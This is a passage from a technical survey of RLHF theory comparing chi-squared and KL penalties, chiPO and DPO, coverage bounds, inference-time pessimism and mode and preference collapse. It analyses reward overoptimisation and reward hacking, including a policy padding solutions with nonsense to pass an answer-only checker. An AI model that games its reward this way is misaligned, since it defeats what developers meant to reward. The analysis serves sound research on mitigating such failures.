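Let $e(y)$ be the reward model's error and $\varepsilon$ its root-mean-square error under the reference. The average size of the error under another policy $\pi$ is

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi|e| = \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[w\,|e|\big] \le \sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[w^2]}\,\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[e^2]} = \sqrt{C(\pi)}\;\varepsilon.$$

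The inequality is Cauchy–Schwarz. The last step holds because the average of $w^2$ under the reference equals the average of $w$ under the policy, which is the coverage coefficient $C(\pi) = 1 + 2\chi^2$. The two sides are equal when $|e|$ is proportional to $w$, so for every policy some pattern of errors reaches the bound.

Now suppose that $\hat\pi$ maximises the learned reward minus $\beta\chi^2(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$, and compare it with any other policy $\pi'$. Applying the bound to both policies gives

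$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi'}[r^\star] - \mathbb{E}_{\hat\pi}[r^\star] \le \left(\sqrt{C(\pi')}\,\varepsilon + \tfrac{\beta}{2}C(\pi')\right) + \left(\sqrt{C(\hat\pi)}\,\varepsilon - \tfrac{\beta}{2}C(\hat\pi)\right).$$

$C(\hat\pi)$ is unknown before training, but the second bracket can't exceed $\varepsilon^2/(2\beta)$ for any value of it, because the penalty eventually grows faster than the possible error. Choosing $\beta = \varepsilon/\sqrt{C(\pi')}$ makes the whole bound $2\sqrt{C(\pi')}\,\varepsilon$. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the learned policy then scores at most 0.28 below "always A" from the four-response example. The bound applies to true reward, with no penalty subtracted.

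A KL penalty can't produce this cancellation, because $C$ can be very large while the KL is small. In the earlier example of an overrated response with reference probability 0.0001, the KL-penalised optimum at $\beta = 0.1$ gave that response 69% of the time, compared with 0.11% for the χ²-penalised optimum.

Brekelmans, Genewein and colleagues (2022), in *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary*, connect penalties to pessimism more generally. For a wide family of penalties, the penalised objective is a lower bound on what the policy earns under any reward function in a set around the estimate, and the penalty determines the shape of that set. The χ² penalty suits reward models fitted to samples from the reference, because the Cauchy–Schwarz argument uses mean-square error, which is small for such models.

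### χPO

Huang, Zhan and colleagues turn this idea into a variant of DPO called χ² preference optimization (χPO). Let $w_+$ and $w_-$ be the probability ratios of the winning and losing responses. DPO compares $\log w_+$ with $\log w_-$, while χPO puts both ratios through a different function:

$$-\log\sigma\big(\beta\,\phi(w_+) - \beta\,\phi(w_-)\big), \qquad \phi(w) = w + \log w.$$

The algorithm also clips the difference inside the sigmoid to $[-2R, 2R]$, where $R$ is the highest possible reward. The function $\phi$ is the derivative of $\tfrac12(w-1)^2 + w\log w$, so the penalty is χ² plus KL. The χ² part provides the pessimism, while the KL part keeps probabilities from reaching zero, as the DPO derivation requires.

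The mixed penalty limits how far any response can rise. At the optimum, $\phi(w)$ differs between two responses by their reward difference divided by $\beta$, which is at most $R/\beta$. Probabilities add up to one, so some response has $w \le 1$ and therefore $\phi(w) \le 1$. Every other response then has $\phi(w) \le 1 + R/\beta$, and since $\log w$ is positive when $w$ is above 1,

$$w \le 1 + \frac{R}{\beta}.$$

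For $R = 1$ and $\beta = 0.1$, the limit on how much a probability can rise is a factor of 11, compared with 22,000 under KL alone. Probabilities can still fall by a factor of up to $e^{R/\beta}$, as they can under KL. Forward KL does the opposite, limiting falls tightly but not rises.

The main theorem assumes that people's choices follow the Bradley–Terry model, that the compared responses come from the reference, and that the class of available policies $\Pi$ contains the optimum of the mixed objective. It also assumes that the implicit rewards $\beta\phi(w)$ of any two responses to a prompt differ by at most $V$, for every policy in the class. With $n$ comparisons, and with probability at least $1-\delta$, the learned policy satisfies

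$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi'}[r^\star] - \mathbb{E}_{\hat\pi}[r^\star] \lesssim Ve^{2R}\sqrt{\frac{C(\pi')L}{n}} + \beta\,C(\pi') + \frac{V^2e^{4R}L}{\beta n}, \qquad L = \log\frac{|\Pi|}{\delta},$$

for all comparators $\pi'$ at once, up to a universal constant. With the best $\beta$ for a given comparator, only the first term matters, so the number of comparisons needed for a loss of $\epsilon$ grows as $C(\pi')/\epsilon^2$. A developer who doesn't know $C(\pi')$ can set $\beta$ in proportion to $1/\sqrt n$, and the bound then contains $C(\pi')$ instead of its square root. The factor $e^{2R}$ grows with the range of rewards for the same reason as $\kappa$ did earlier.

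The assumption about $V$ is a form of all-policy coverage, because it implies that no policy in the class has a ratio much above $V/\beta$. Huang, Zhan and colleagues defend it by pointing out that the mixed optimum obeys this limit anyway, so discarding every policy that breaks the limit doesn't discard the optimum. The same step would not work for DPO, because its optimum can have ratios as large as $e^{R/\beta}$ and might be discarded. The defense is statistically sound, but nobody can filter a neural network's possible weights this way, so clipping is the practical substitute.

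### A problem that defeats DPO

A small constructed problem shows how the two methods differ. A prompt has four possible responses, $a_0$ to $a_3$. For $n$ comparisons, the reference policy gives $a_0$ with probability ½, $a_1$ and $a_2$ with probability $1/(2n)$ each, and $a_3$ otherwise. The learner knows that $a_0$ has reward ½, that either $a_1$ or $a_2$ has reward 1, and that the other two have reward 0. In fact, $a_1$ has reward 1.

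For large $n$, there is about a 13% chance that the data contain neither $a_1$ nor $a_2$. The two reward functions then fit the data equally well, and the learner may pick the wrong one. No method can reliably find $a_1$ here, but a good method should still do about as well as the policy that always gives $a_0$, whose coverage coefficient is only 2.

Suppose $n = 1{,}000$, $\beta = 1/\sqrt n \approx 0.03$, and the learner picks the wrong reward function. DPO then outputs the worthless $a_2$ more than 99.9% of the time and loses almost the full 0.5, while χPO outputs $a_0$ 99.2% of the time and loses 0.004. DPO does badly for every $\beta$ up to $1/(2\log n)$, which is 0.07 here. At that value it still outputs $a_2$ about half the time.

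A larger $\beta$ rescues DPO on this prompt. At $\beta = 1/\log n \approx 0.14$, it gives $a_0$ 94% of the time and loses only 0.03. So Huang, Zhan and colleagues add a second prompt on which a large $\beta$ is harmful. There, $a_0$ is better than everything else by a small margin of $\log 2/(2\log n)$, and a policy with a strong KL penalty doesn't move far enough towards it. They prove that DPO's loss over the two prompts is at least a constant for small $\beta$ and at least of order $1/\log n$ for larger $\beta$. In the unlucky case, the average losses over the two prompts are approximately:

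| Comparisons | DPO with its best $\beta$ | χPO with $\beta = 1/\sqrt n$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.025 | 0.010 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.006 | 0.00006 |

The difference is modest at 1,000 comparisons and large at a million. Halving a loss that shrinks as $1/\log n$ requires squaring the number of comparisons, while halving one that shrinks as $1/\sqrt n$ requires only quadrupling it. The result is worst-case, because the problem changes with $n$ and ties must be broken unfavorably.

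Several papers from 2024 instead proposed adding a term to the DPO loss that rewards the policy for keeping the reference's responses likely. Their guarantees assume that the set of reward functions is convex, which isn't true of the set a neural network can represent. In the problem above, the extra term has the same value for both reward functions, so it can't break the tie either.

χPO avoids DPO's likelihood displacement in this problem, but the mixed penalty does not prevent displacement in general. Its function is lowest at $w \approx 0.57$, which is below the threshold of 1 that Pipano and colleagues set. Under their alternative objective, a recorded response that is worse than the best unseen one by 1 falls to 0.0045% of its reference probability at $\beta = 0.1$, hardly better than the 0.0017% for DPO.

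### The summarisation experiment

Huang, Zhan and colleagues also trained a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model on the TL;DR summaries. GPT-4o compared the model's summaries with the dataset's own on 512 prompts. The table gives win rates with standard errors over three runs.

| $\beta$ | Passes over the data | χPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5 ± 1.3% | 55.8 ± 2.1% |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1 ± 0.6% | 50.3 ± 0.8% |
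| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0 ± 1.6% | 38.0 ± 0.7% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6 ± 1.6% | 14.7 ± 3.9% |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8 ± 2.3% | 3.4 ± 1.5% |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6 ± 0.8% | 0.5 ± 0.2% |

χPO and DPO show no clear difference in the first row, which uses the usual setting for DPO. χPO's advantage is that it still works with long training and weak penalties, which severely degrade DPO. Part of this advantage is expected, because at equal $\beta$ the χPO penalty is the KL penalty plus an additional term, and χPO's policies did stay closer to the reference.

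The experiment also differs from the theorem's setting. Large ratios made training unstable, so the χPO runs used a modified function, $w^a + \gamma\log w$, with $a$ and $\gamma$ chosen by a small search. In five of the six settings, $a$ was ¼, which corresponds to a weaker penalty than χ², and the theory gives a slower rate for that weaker penalty. The evaluation also used greedy decoding, which picks the most probable token at every step and so makes each model a deterministic policy, while the theorem is about the policy that samples from the model. The results support using stronger penalties against overoptimization, but they don't test the bound.

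### Preferences that no reward can explain

The guarantee relies on the Bradley–Terry model, which assumes that preferences come from a reward function. But real preferences can be circular, with people preferring one answer to a second, the second to a third, and the third to the first. No reward function fits such preferences, so theorists look instead for a minimax winner, a policy that no rival beats more than half the time.

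Huang, Zhan and colleagues prove that covering the winner is then not enough. They construct two problems that differ only in people's preferences. In both, the data cover a minimax winner with a ratio of at most 2. For any algorithm and any amount of data, the learned policy in one of the problems has a rival that beats it at least 53% of the time on average.

To see why, suppose answers 1 and 2 each make up half the data and tie with each other, and answer 3 never appears. Either answer 1 beats answer 3 two-thirds of the time and answer 3 always beats answer 2, or the same holds with answers 1 and 2 swapped. The winner is answer 1 in the first case and answer 2 in the second. Both are well covered, but the data are identical in the two cases. The safest choice gives answer 3 half the time and splits the rest equally between the other two, and some rival still beats it 58% of the time. A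 learner with a reward function can ignore responses it knows nothing about, but here it has to know how those responses would fare against its own.

An iterative version of χPO, in which the policy plays against earlier versions of itself, has a guarantee under a stronger condition. For any policy, the data must cover an opponent that does nearly as well against it as the best opponent does. This is still weaker than requiring the data to cover every policy.

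### Optima with zero probabilities

Without the KL term, the optimum has a simple form, which Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) use in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*:

$$\pi(y) = \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,\max\left\{0,\ \frac{r(y)-\lambda}{\beta}\right\},$$

where $\lambda$ makes the probabilities add up to one. Any response with a reward of $\lambda$ or less has probability zero, even if the reference gives it often.

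Take two equally likely responses with rewards 1 and 0. Their ratios must add up to 2, and while both are positive they differ by $1/\beta$. Once $\beta$ falls to 0.5, the difference reaches 2 and the worse response disappears:

| $\beta$ | χ² alone | KL alone | χ² plus KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.75 and 0.25 | 0.73 and 0.27 | 0.62 and 0.38 |
| 0.5 | 1 and 0 | 0.88 and 0.12 | 0.74 and 0.26 |
| 0.1 | 1 and 0 | 0.99995 and 0.00005 | 0.9997 and 0.0003 |

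Brekelmans and colleagues study the wider family of α-divergences, which behave the same way for orders above 1. At these orders, the exponential in the KL formula becomes a power function truncated at zero, and χ² is the order-2 case. They describe sparse policies as an important motivation for these penalties, so the zeros are an advantage in other parts of reinforcement learning.

Zero probabilities are a problem for DPO's algebra. In the two-response example with $\beta = 0.5$, every reward gap of 1 or more produces the same policy, so nobody can recover the gap from the policy. χPO includes a KL term only for this reason. Huang, Zhan and colleagues show that their guarantee is the same for any nonzero KL weight $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. With $\gamma = 0.001$ and $\beta = 0.1$, the worse response has a probability of about $e^{-8000}$, which is positive, as the derivation requires, but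 too small for the response ever to be sampled in practice. They also prove a similar guarantee for a method that fits a separate reward model and then applies a smoothed χ² penalty with no KL term. This method doesn't have to recover rewards from the policy, so its guarantee doesn't need positive probabilities.

A policy can give many responses zero probability without being nearly deterministic. The formula implies that the χ² optimum puts all its probability on one response $y$ only if the reward of $y$ exceeds that of every other response by at least $\beta/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$. At $\beta = 0.1$, the required gap is 0.2 for response A in the four-response example and 10 for response D. So if D has reward 1 and the others 0, the χ² optimum gives D about 11% of the time and A 45% of the time, while the KL optimum gives D 99.6% of the time. For the 200-token response with a reference probability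 of 7 in 10 billion, the gap would have to be about 140 million.

The limit on how far probabilities can rise, $w \le 1 + R/\beta$, holds with or without the KL term, and it puts a lower bound on the optimum's entropy. Suppose the reference gives each response a probability of at most one in a million. At $\beta = 0.1$ and with rewards between 0 and 1, the χ² optimum gives each response a probability of at most 11 in a million, so its entropy is at least 11.4 nats. Under KL alone, one response could reach 2.2%, and the guaranteed entropy is only 3.8 nats. A χ² penalty can reduce the probability of bad responses to zero, but its optimum can be nearly deterministic only where the reference already concentrates on a few responses. A real training run may stop far from that optimum.

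### Deterministic comparators

The guarantees hold for any comparator, including a deterministic one. But the χPO bound is useless in practice for a policy that always gives the same 200-token response ($C$ of about 1.4 billion). With $R = 1$ and $V = 2$, guaranteeing a loss of at most 0.1 requires about 30 trillion times $L$ comparisons, ignoring universal constants. For a policy that only filters out wrong answers ($C$ of 5), it requires about 110,000 times $L$.

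Huang, Zhan and colleagues treat the response as a sequence of token choices and get the same bound, with $C$ still averaged over whole responses. Without more assumptions, a better algorithm couldn't improve the bound much. Huang, Block and colleagues prove that for any algorithm and any coverage level of at least 16 that the reference allows, there is a problem on which the loss is at least $\tfrac14\sqrt{C}\,\varepsilon$, which is within a factor of eight of the upper bound derived above.

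### A rate with no coverage condition

Zhao, Ji and colleagues, who also proved the fast rate for reverse KL, found that a χ² penalty removes the coverage coefficient. Their theorem covers penalties whose function $f$ is strongly convex, meaning that its second derivative never falls below some positive number $\alpha$. This includes χ², whose second derivative is 1 everywhere, but not reverse KL, whose second derivative is $1/w$ and approaches zero as the ratio $w$ grows.

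The algorithm fits the rewards by least squares and then computes the optimal policy for them, with no pessimistic correction. To bring the loss on the penalised objective down to $\epsilon$, it needs about $1/(\alpha\beta\epsilon)$ times the logarithm of the reward class's size in samples. A matching lower bound shows that this is nearly the best possible.

For χ², a short calculation explains why coverage disappears. If no probability reaches zero, the optimal ratio is a linear function of the reward, $w = 1 + (r - \bar r)/\beta$, where $\bar r$ is the average reward under the reference. Putting in the estimated reward instead of the true one lowers the penalised objective by exactly

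$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}(\hat r - r^\star)}{2\beta}.$$

The loss is at most $\varepsilon^2/(2\beta)$, even when some probabilities are zero. The only error in this bound is the error under the reference policy, which we can measure from the data.

The guarantee depends on coverage again when it is stated for true reward. A comparator's penalised value is lower than its true reward by $\beta(C-1)/2$. At $\beta = 0.1$, this gap is 0.05 for "always A" and 4.95 for "always D". Adding the gap to the estimation loss and choosing the best $\beta$ gives a bound of $\varepsilon\sqrt{C-1}$, which depends on coverage in the same way as before. The penalised problem is easy because the penalty already lowers the value of poorly covered policies.

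Zhao, Ji and colleagues tested the contrast in simulations and on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. They compared a uniform reference policy with one that put half its probability on a single choice. The choice of reference mattered considerably under KL until the sample was large, but the difference vanished quickly under χ². The theorem doesn't extend to every f-divergence, and *f-Divergence Regularized RLHF* (2026) notes that unified analyses of the whole family are still lacking.

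### Choosing responses at inference time

The χ² optimum can also be sampled without training a new model. Huang, Block and colleagues start from best-of-$N$ sampling, which can't raise any response's probability more than $N$-fold, so the reward error grows by at most a factor of $\sqrt N$. With a small $N$, sampling may miss the good responses, and with a large $N$ it finds those the reward model overrates. They prove that in some problems, even with the best $N$, the loss shrinks only as $\varepsilon^{2/3}$.

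Their alternative, InferenceTimePessimism, draws $N$ responses from the reference and uses their scores to estimate $\lambda$ in the formula for the χ² optimum. It then goes through a set of responses, accepting each with probability proportional to $\max\{0, (\hat r(y)-\lambda)/\beta\}$, and returns the first one it accepts. It never accepts a response that scores below $\lambda$. Zero probabilities do no harm here because the method never needs to recover a reward from a probability.

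With the right $\beta$, the loss is of order $\sqrt{C}\,\varepsilon$, and for a fixed $\beta$ the guarantee doesn't worsen as $N$ grows. The limit on ratios also reduces the number of attempts needed for sampling. At $\beta = 0.1$ and rewards up to 1, the second step takes at most about 11 attempts on average, while sampling the KL optimum in the same way could take about 22,000.

In tests with Phi-3-Mini, a small open model, the gain was clearest when the reward model was poor. On GSM8K, a set of school math problems, best-of-8,192 was 5.6% less accurate than the reference when it used the weakest of four reward models. InferenceTimePessimism was 0.9% more accurate than the reference, which is within the margin of error. With the strongest reward model, best-of-8,192 gained 13.1% and InferenceTimePessimism 12.4%. Across three tasks and four reward models, InferenceTimePessimism had the higher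 average in 8 of 12 cases, but many differences were not statistically significant, and it had the benefit of a tuned $\beta$.

Huang, Block and colleagues suspect that the advantage doesn't show up because of the tasks. If an answer is either right or wrong, the best policy can raise the probability of every right answer by the same factor. Its average ratio then equals its largest ratio, in which case their theory predicts that best-of-$N$ is nearly optimal.

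### Penalising where a policy goes

A small change to a policy that acts over many steps can greatly change which states it visits. Suppose an agent opens a certain door at the start of 1% of its 100-step episodes and spends the rest of each such episode in the room behind it. A new policy that always opens the door, but otherwise acts as before, has an average KL divergence from the original of only 0.05 nats per step. Yet it spends nearly all its time in a room where the original policy spent 1% of its time, and where the reward function may be badly wrong.

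*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) therefore applies the χ² penalty to occupancy measures. An occupancy measure is the distribution of situations a policy encounters and actions it takes in them, with later steps usually counting for less. In the example, the coverage coefficient between the two occupancy measures is close to 100. The distinction matters for agents whose surroundings respond to them. It mostly disappears for a single chatbot reply, because the situation is the text so far and the probability of a whole response already reflects how likely the model was to reach each point in it.

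Laidlaw and colleagues also define reward hacking in a way that fits this penalty. They call a proxy reward reasonable if it correlates with the true reward over the situations that a base policy encounters. Reward hacking occurs when optimising such a proxy achieves less true reward than the base policy does. In a traffic simulator, for instance, average speed is a good proxy for short journey times as long as cars drive normally.

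They prove that maximising the proxy minus a suitable penalty gives a lower bound on the improvement in true reward. The Cauchy–Schwarz step shows how such a bound arises. Let $\rho$ be the correlation, and measure both rewards in standard deviations under the base policy. The part of the true reward that the proxy doesn't explain has variance $1-\rho^2$, so

$$\text{true gain} \ge \rho \times \text{proxy gain} - \sqrt{(1-\rho^2)(C-1)}.$$

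With a correlation of 0.9 and a coverage coefficient of 2, a proxy gain of one standard deviation guarantees a true gain of at least 0.46 standard deviations. If the coefficient is 100, the same proxy gain could come with a true loss of more than 3 standard deviations. The new policy can be deterministic, as long as the base policy often met the same situations and took the same actions in them.

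The experiments covered traffic control, pandemic policy, blood glucose regulation and RLHF. Nobody can compute occupancy measures directly in such settings, so Laidlaw and colleagues trained a second network to tell the two policies' behaviour apart and estimated the divergence from its output. Penalising occupancy measures led to higher true reward than penalising action probabilities in all environments. The χ² version was usually less sensitive than KL to the penalty's strength and often reached a higher true reward.

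## Why the training objectives favour concentrated policies

A trained policy can be concentrated because the best policy under its objective is concentrated, or because training stopped at some other policy that happens to be concentrated. This section mostly covers the first case by describing the policy each objective would produce with perfect optimisation. The next section covers the path training takes.

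### Reward alone

A policy's expected reward, $\sum_y \pi(y)\,r(y)$, is a weighted average of rewards, so it can't exceed the largest of them. If a single response has the highest reward, the only optimal policy gives that response every time, however small its lead. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li et al., 2024) gives the example of two responses, one of which 51% of people prefer. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the preferred response's reward is only 0.04 higher, but a policy that maximises reward alone never gives the other one.

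When several responses tie for the highest reward, a deterministic policy is still optimal, but it is no longer the only optimal policy. An automatic checker typically gives 1 to every correct response and 0 to every wrong one, so a policy that always answers correctly earns 1 whether it repeats one response or spreads its probability over thousands. If A and B are the correct responses in the four-response example, "always A", "always B" and every mixture of the two are optimal. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, calls this a degeneracy of binary rewards. *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (2026) makes the same observation and attributes the concentration to the dynamics of training.

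Some papers claim more than this. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (Ma, Wen and colleagues, 2026) states that without an entropy term, any optimal policy puts all its probability on a single correct response. Its short proof treats the problem as a linear programme, which has a solution at a corner of the feasible set, where the policy is deterministic. That shows only that some optimal policy is deterministic. A policy that splits its probability evenly between two correct responses is also optimal, which contradicts the claim. Ma and colleagues also found that training raised the average confidence of Qwen3-8B, an open model, from about 0.88 to above 0.98, a rise that the binary objective allows but doesn't explain.

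*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) likewise calls collapse "a structural consequence of the expected-return objective itself", and argues for this from idealised learning dynamics. At the optimum, the claim holds whenever one outcome is even slightly better than the rest, but it fails when the best outcomes tie exactly, as they normally do with a binary checker.

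### Ties under a KL penalty

A KL penalty of any strength breaks the tie. The optimum multiplies the probability of every correct response by the same factor, so correct responses keep the proportions they had under the reference. As the penalty coefficient β goes to zero, the probability of a wrong response also goes to zero, and the optimum approaches the reference restricted to correct responses and rescaled, which Dymetman calls the filtered model. He proves that no other fully correct policy is as close to the reference in reverse KL. If the reference is correct with probability $s$, the filtered model's distance from it is $-\log s$, or 2.3 nats for a reference that is right 10% of the time.

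Getting near the filtered model doesn't take a very weak penalty. The accuracy of the optimum is

$$\frac{s\,e^{1/\beta}}{1-s+s\,e^{1/\beta}}.$$

With $s = 0.1$, accuracy reaches 90% at $\beta = 0.23$ and 99.96% at $\beta = 0.1$.

*Beyond RLHF* (2025) argues that developers should let β shrink to zero as they gather more data, but that the solution to the KL-penalised objective then becomes deterministic, which is undesirable in a language model. The solution does become deterministic with a learned reward model, because its scores almost never tie exactly. With a binary checker, the limit is the filtered model, which can be as varied as the reference model's correct answers.

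### When rewards differ slightly

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, a paper that appeared at the ICLR conference in 2026, ask whether the optimum of the penalised objective is diverse in the first place. Their main tool is the ratio between two responses' probabilities at the optimum, which appeared earlier for DPO in terms of preferences. In terms of rewards, it is

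$$\frac{\pi^\star(y)}{\pi^\star(y')} = e^{(r(y)-r(y'))/\beta} \times \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y')}.$$

The table shows how often the optimal policy gives the lower-reward response when two responses are equally likely under the reference policy and their rewards differ by 0.1.

| $\beta$ | Reverse KL penalty | Forward KL penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 27% | 29% |
| 0.01 | 1 in 22,000 | 4.8% |
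| 0.001 | 4 in 10⁴⁴ | 0.5% |

GX-Chen and colleagues describe 0.001 as a commonly used value. A gap of 0.1 can also be very small on a reward model's scale. In their chat experiment, the average reward rose from about 11 to 15 during training.

All these optima have full support, but their effective support can be much smaller. At $\beta = 0.01$ under reverse KL, a set of 10,000 samples has only about a 36% chance of including the weaker response, even though that response is nearly as good as the other.

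When two responses have equal rewards, the ratio of their probabilities stays the same as under the reference, whatever the value of β. GX-Chen and colleagues count this as a second source of collapse. If A and D are the only correct responses, the optimum for small β produces A 98% of the time and D 2%, and weakening the penalty further doesn't help D. "Collapse" is a strong word for this, since the objective preserves the imbalance between A and D without increasing it, and D's probability nearly doubles from its original 1%.

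When both rewards and reference probabilities differ, the penalty strength β determines which response is more likely under the optimal policy. In one simulation, a response with reward 0.75 has a log-probability of −4.05 under the reference, and a response with reward 1 has −5.95. The two are equally likely at the optimum when β is $0.25/1.9 \approx 0.13$. The lower-reward response is more likely above that value and the higher-reward one below it, so only a narrow range of β keeps both common.

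### Is reverse KL to blame?

Many researchers attribute concentrated policies to the direction of the KL divergence. Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues (2026), in *Whatever Remains Must Be True*, argue that reinforcement learning loses diversity because it implicitly minimises a reverse KL, which is "mode-seeking", and *Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026) takes the same view. The intuition comes from fitting a simple distribution to a complicated one, such as a single bell curve to a target with two peaks. Minimising reverse KL puts the curve on one peak, while minimising forward KL stretches it over both.

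GX-Chen and colleagues reply that the intuition depends on the bell curve being too simple to match the target. If a policy is flexible enough to match its target exactly, minimising the divergence in either direction brings it to zero, so if the trained policy has one peak, the target had one peak. They also prove that training with a forward KL penalty isn't equivalent to minimising forward KL towards any fixed target, so it won't necessarily show the mass-covering behaviour people expect.

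Forward KL penalties produce concentrated optima. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) derives a bound for a model choosing among solution strategies. If the best strategy has reference probability $p$ and its reward exceeds that of every other strategy by at least $\Delta$, the others' total probability at the optimum is at most $\beta(1-p)/\Delta$. In the example above, with $\beta = 0.01$, the bound is 5% and the exact value is 4.8%.

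The direction of the KL penalty still matters, because forward KL puts a much tighter limit on how far a probability can fall than reverse KL does. GX-Chen and colleagues conclude that coverage depends mainly on β, rewards and reference probabilities, not on the type of KL. This is a fair summary at $\beta = 0.1$ but a poor one at $\beta = 0.01$, where the two penalties differ by a factor of about a thousand.

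### Changing the target

If the objective has a narrow optimum, one remedy is to change the objective. GX-Chen and colleagues do this with Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA). They choose a threshold τ for a good response and, in each batch, an anchor $z$, the good response that is most likely under the reference. Every other good response then gets the reward

$$\bar r(y) = r(z) + \beta\log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(z)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)},$$

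and responses below the threshold keep their original reward. Substituting this into the formula for the optimum cancels $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$, so all good responses end up equally likely. If A and D are correct and $\beta = 0.1$, D gets a bonus of 0.39, and the optimum gives each of them just under 50%.

The cancellation is attractive for short answers and for molecules, but it would be a problem for long text if training reached the optimum. A checker that tests only the final answer passes a solution padded with nonsense, and at the optimum MARA would make that solution as likely as a natural one. Since there are vastly more padded solutions than natural ones, the policy would mostly produce padded ones. In practice, the bonus applies only to responses that the policy samples, which should keep training well away from this optimum.

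In their simplest experiment, they prompted Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, to pick 1 or 2 at random and gave a reward of 1 for either number in the right format. Across a range of β values and random seeds, all but one of the runs with an ordinary KL penalty ended up producing only one number. With MARA, many runs settled near an even split. Most of the collapsed runs gave 1, which the base model already favoured.

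That experiment is weaker evidence for the theory than it looks. With equal rewards, the optimum keeps the reference's proportions of 1s and 2s, which favour 1, so the runs that ended on 2 can't have been at the optimum. For the runs that ended on 1, the theory predicts a preference for 1 but not the disappearance of 2, unless the base model hardly ever gave 2. Something in the course of training must explain the results that the theory doesn't.

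The other results are mixed but mostly favourable. On open-ended chat, a 1.7-billion-parameter model trained with MARA and forward KL gave 4.6 distinct kinds of answer in ten attempts, against 4.0 for GRPO (standard errors about 0.25), a standard algorithm that compares each response's reward with the rewards of other responses to the same prompt. A second reward model, not used in training, also scored the MARA model higher (1.60 against 1.32), but a measure of how much the answers differed in meaning showed no gain. On one drug-design task, MARA found more distinct high-scoring molecules in 10,000 evaluations than the usual algorithm (6,834 against 6,569), but its molecules were spread less widely over chemical space (59 against 67 on a count that measures spread).

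### When the policy cannot match its target

GX-Chen and colleagues' reply about reverse KL assumes a policy that can represent any distribution. Real networks can't, and Dymetman argues that this makes binary rewards dangerous. Under the penalised objective, one policy scores higher than another whenever its advantage in accuracy exceeds $\beta$ times its extra KL from the reference. An advantage of one percentage point offsets 0.5 nats of extra KL at $\beta = 0.02$ and 10 nats at $\beta = 0.001$. A model that generates token by token can easily write the same correct response every time, but it may be unable to match the filtered model, because its early token probabilities would have to reflect which continuations will be correct. With a weak penalty, a narrow policy that is nearly always right therefore scores higher than a varied one that is right slightly less often.

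He illustrates this with a problem small enough to compute exactly. There are three tokens and 27 sequences of length three, and a sequence is valid if its first and last tokens match. The base model conditions its last token on both earlier ones. The policy conditions each token only on the one immediately before it, so it has no access to the first token when it generates the last and can't represent the filtered model.

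In the run he reports in detail, the policy's entropy was about 3.1 nats near the base model, 1.1 at $\beta = 0.2$ and 0.22 at $\beta = 0.1$, where it gave one sequence 97% of the time. The filtered model's entropy was about 2.0 nats. At $\beta = 0.02$, averaged over eight random base models, validity was 99.6% and entropy was 0.23 nats. The forward KL from the filtered model was 5.86, and the total variation distance was 0.70. The same limited class contains policies much closer to the filtered model. One had a forward KL of 0.95 but was valid just 43% of the time, and another had a total variation distance of 0.36.

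The limited class explains only part of this collapse. A policy that picks a first token and copies it twice gives only 000, 111 and 222. Each choice depends only on the previous token, and the output is always valid. If the policy gives the three sequences in the base model's proportions, it is closer to the base than a policy that always gives 000, so its penalised value is higher at every β. The best policy in the class therefore keeps about three sequences when β is small, but gradient ascent stopped at one. Dymetman finds something similar when the policy can represent the filtered model. Training from the base model with a weak penalty still collapses, but starting from a solution found with a moderate penalty greatly reduces the problem.

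The filtered model itself cannot be the target under reverse KL. It gives wrong responses zero probability, while every softmax policy gives them positive probability, so the divergence is infinite for every policy the network can represent. Forward KL from the filtered model is finite, which is one reason Dymetman, and also Kruszewski and colleagues, use other divergences.

### Preference collapse

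When a policy is trained on human preferences, the alternatives it loses may be opinions that a large minority holds. Xiao and colleagues call the extreme case preference collapse, in which the policy almost entirely ignores minority preferences. This can happen even if the reward model is perfect.

In the earlier example, 51% of people prefer one of two responses. If the reference gives both equally often, the KL-penalised optimum gives the majority's choice 60% of the time at $\beta = 0.1$ and 98% of the time at $\beta = 0.01$. The reference also adds its own bias. If it gives the majority's choice 90% of the time, the optimum does so at least 90% of the time at every $\beta$, so no setting brings that share down to 51%. Xiao and colleagues show that replacing KL with another f-divergence doesn't remove the bias either.

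They look instead for a regulariser $R$ that makes the policy match the reward model's preferences, so that $\pi(y)$ is proportional to $e^{r(y)}$. If training maximises the average of $r(y) + R(\pi(y))$, then at the optimum

$$r(y) + \frac{d}{d\pi}\big[\pi R(\pi)\big] = \text{constant}.$$

Matching requires $r(y) = \log\pi(y)$ plus a constant, so the derivative must equal $-\log\pi$ plus a constant. Solving this differential equation gives $R(\pi) = -\log\pi$, apart from terms that don't affect the optimum. The average of $-\log\pi$ is the entropy, so preference matching means maximising reward plus entropy, with an entropy weight of exactly one and no reference policy. In the example, this gives 51% and 49%.

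*Beyond RLHF* reaches a similar objective from a different starting point. It assumes that people's choices reveal a target language model $\pi^*$, with

$$P(a \text{ beats } b) = \frac{\pi^*(a)^\gamma}{\pi^*(a)^\gamma+\pi^*(b)^\gamma}.$$

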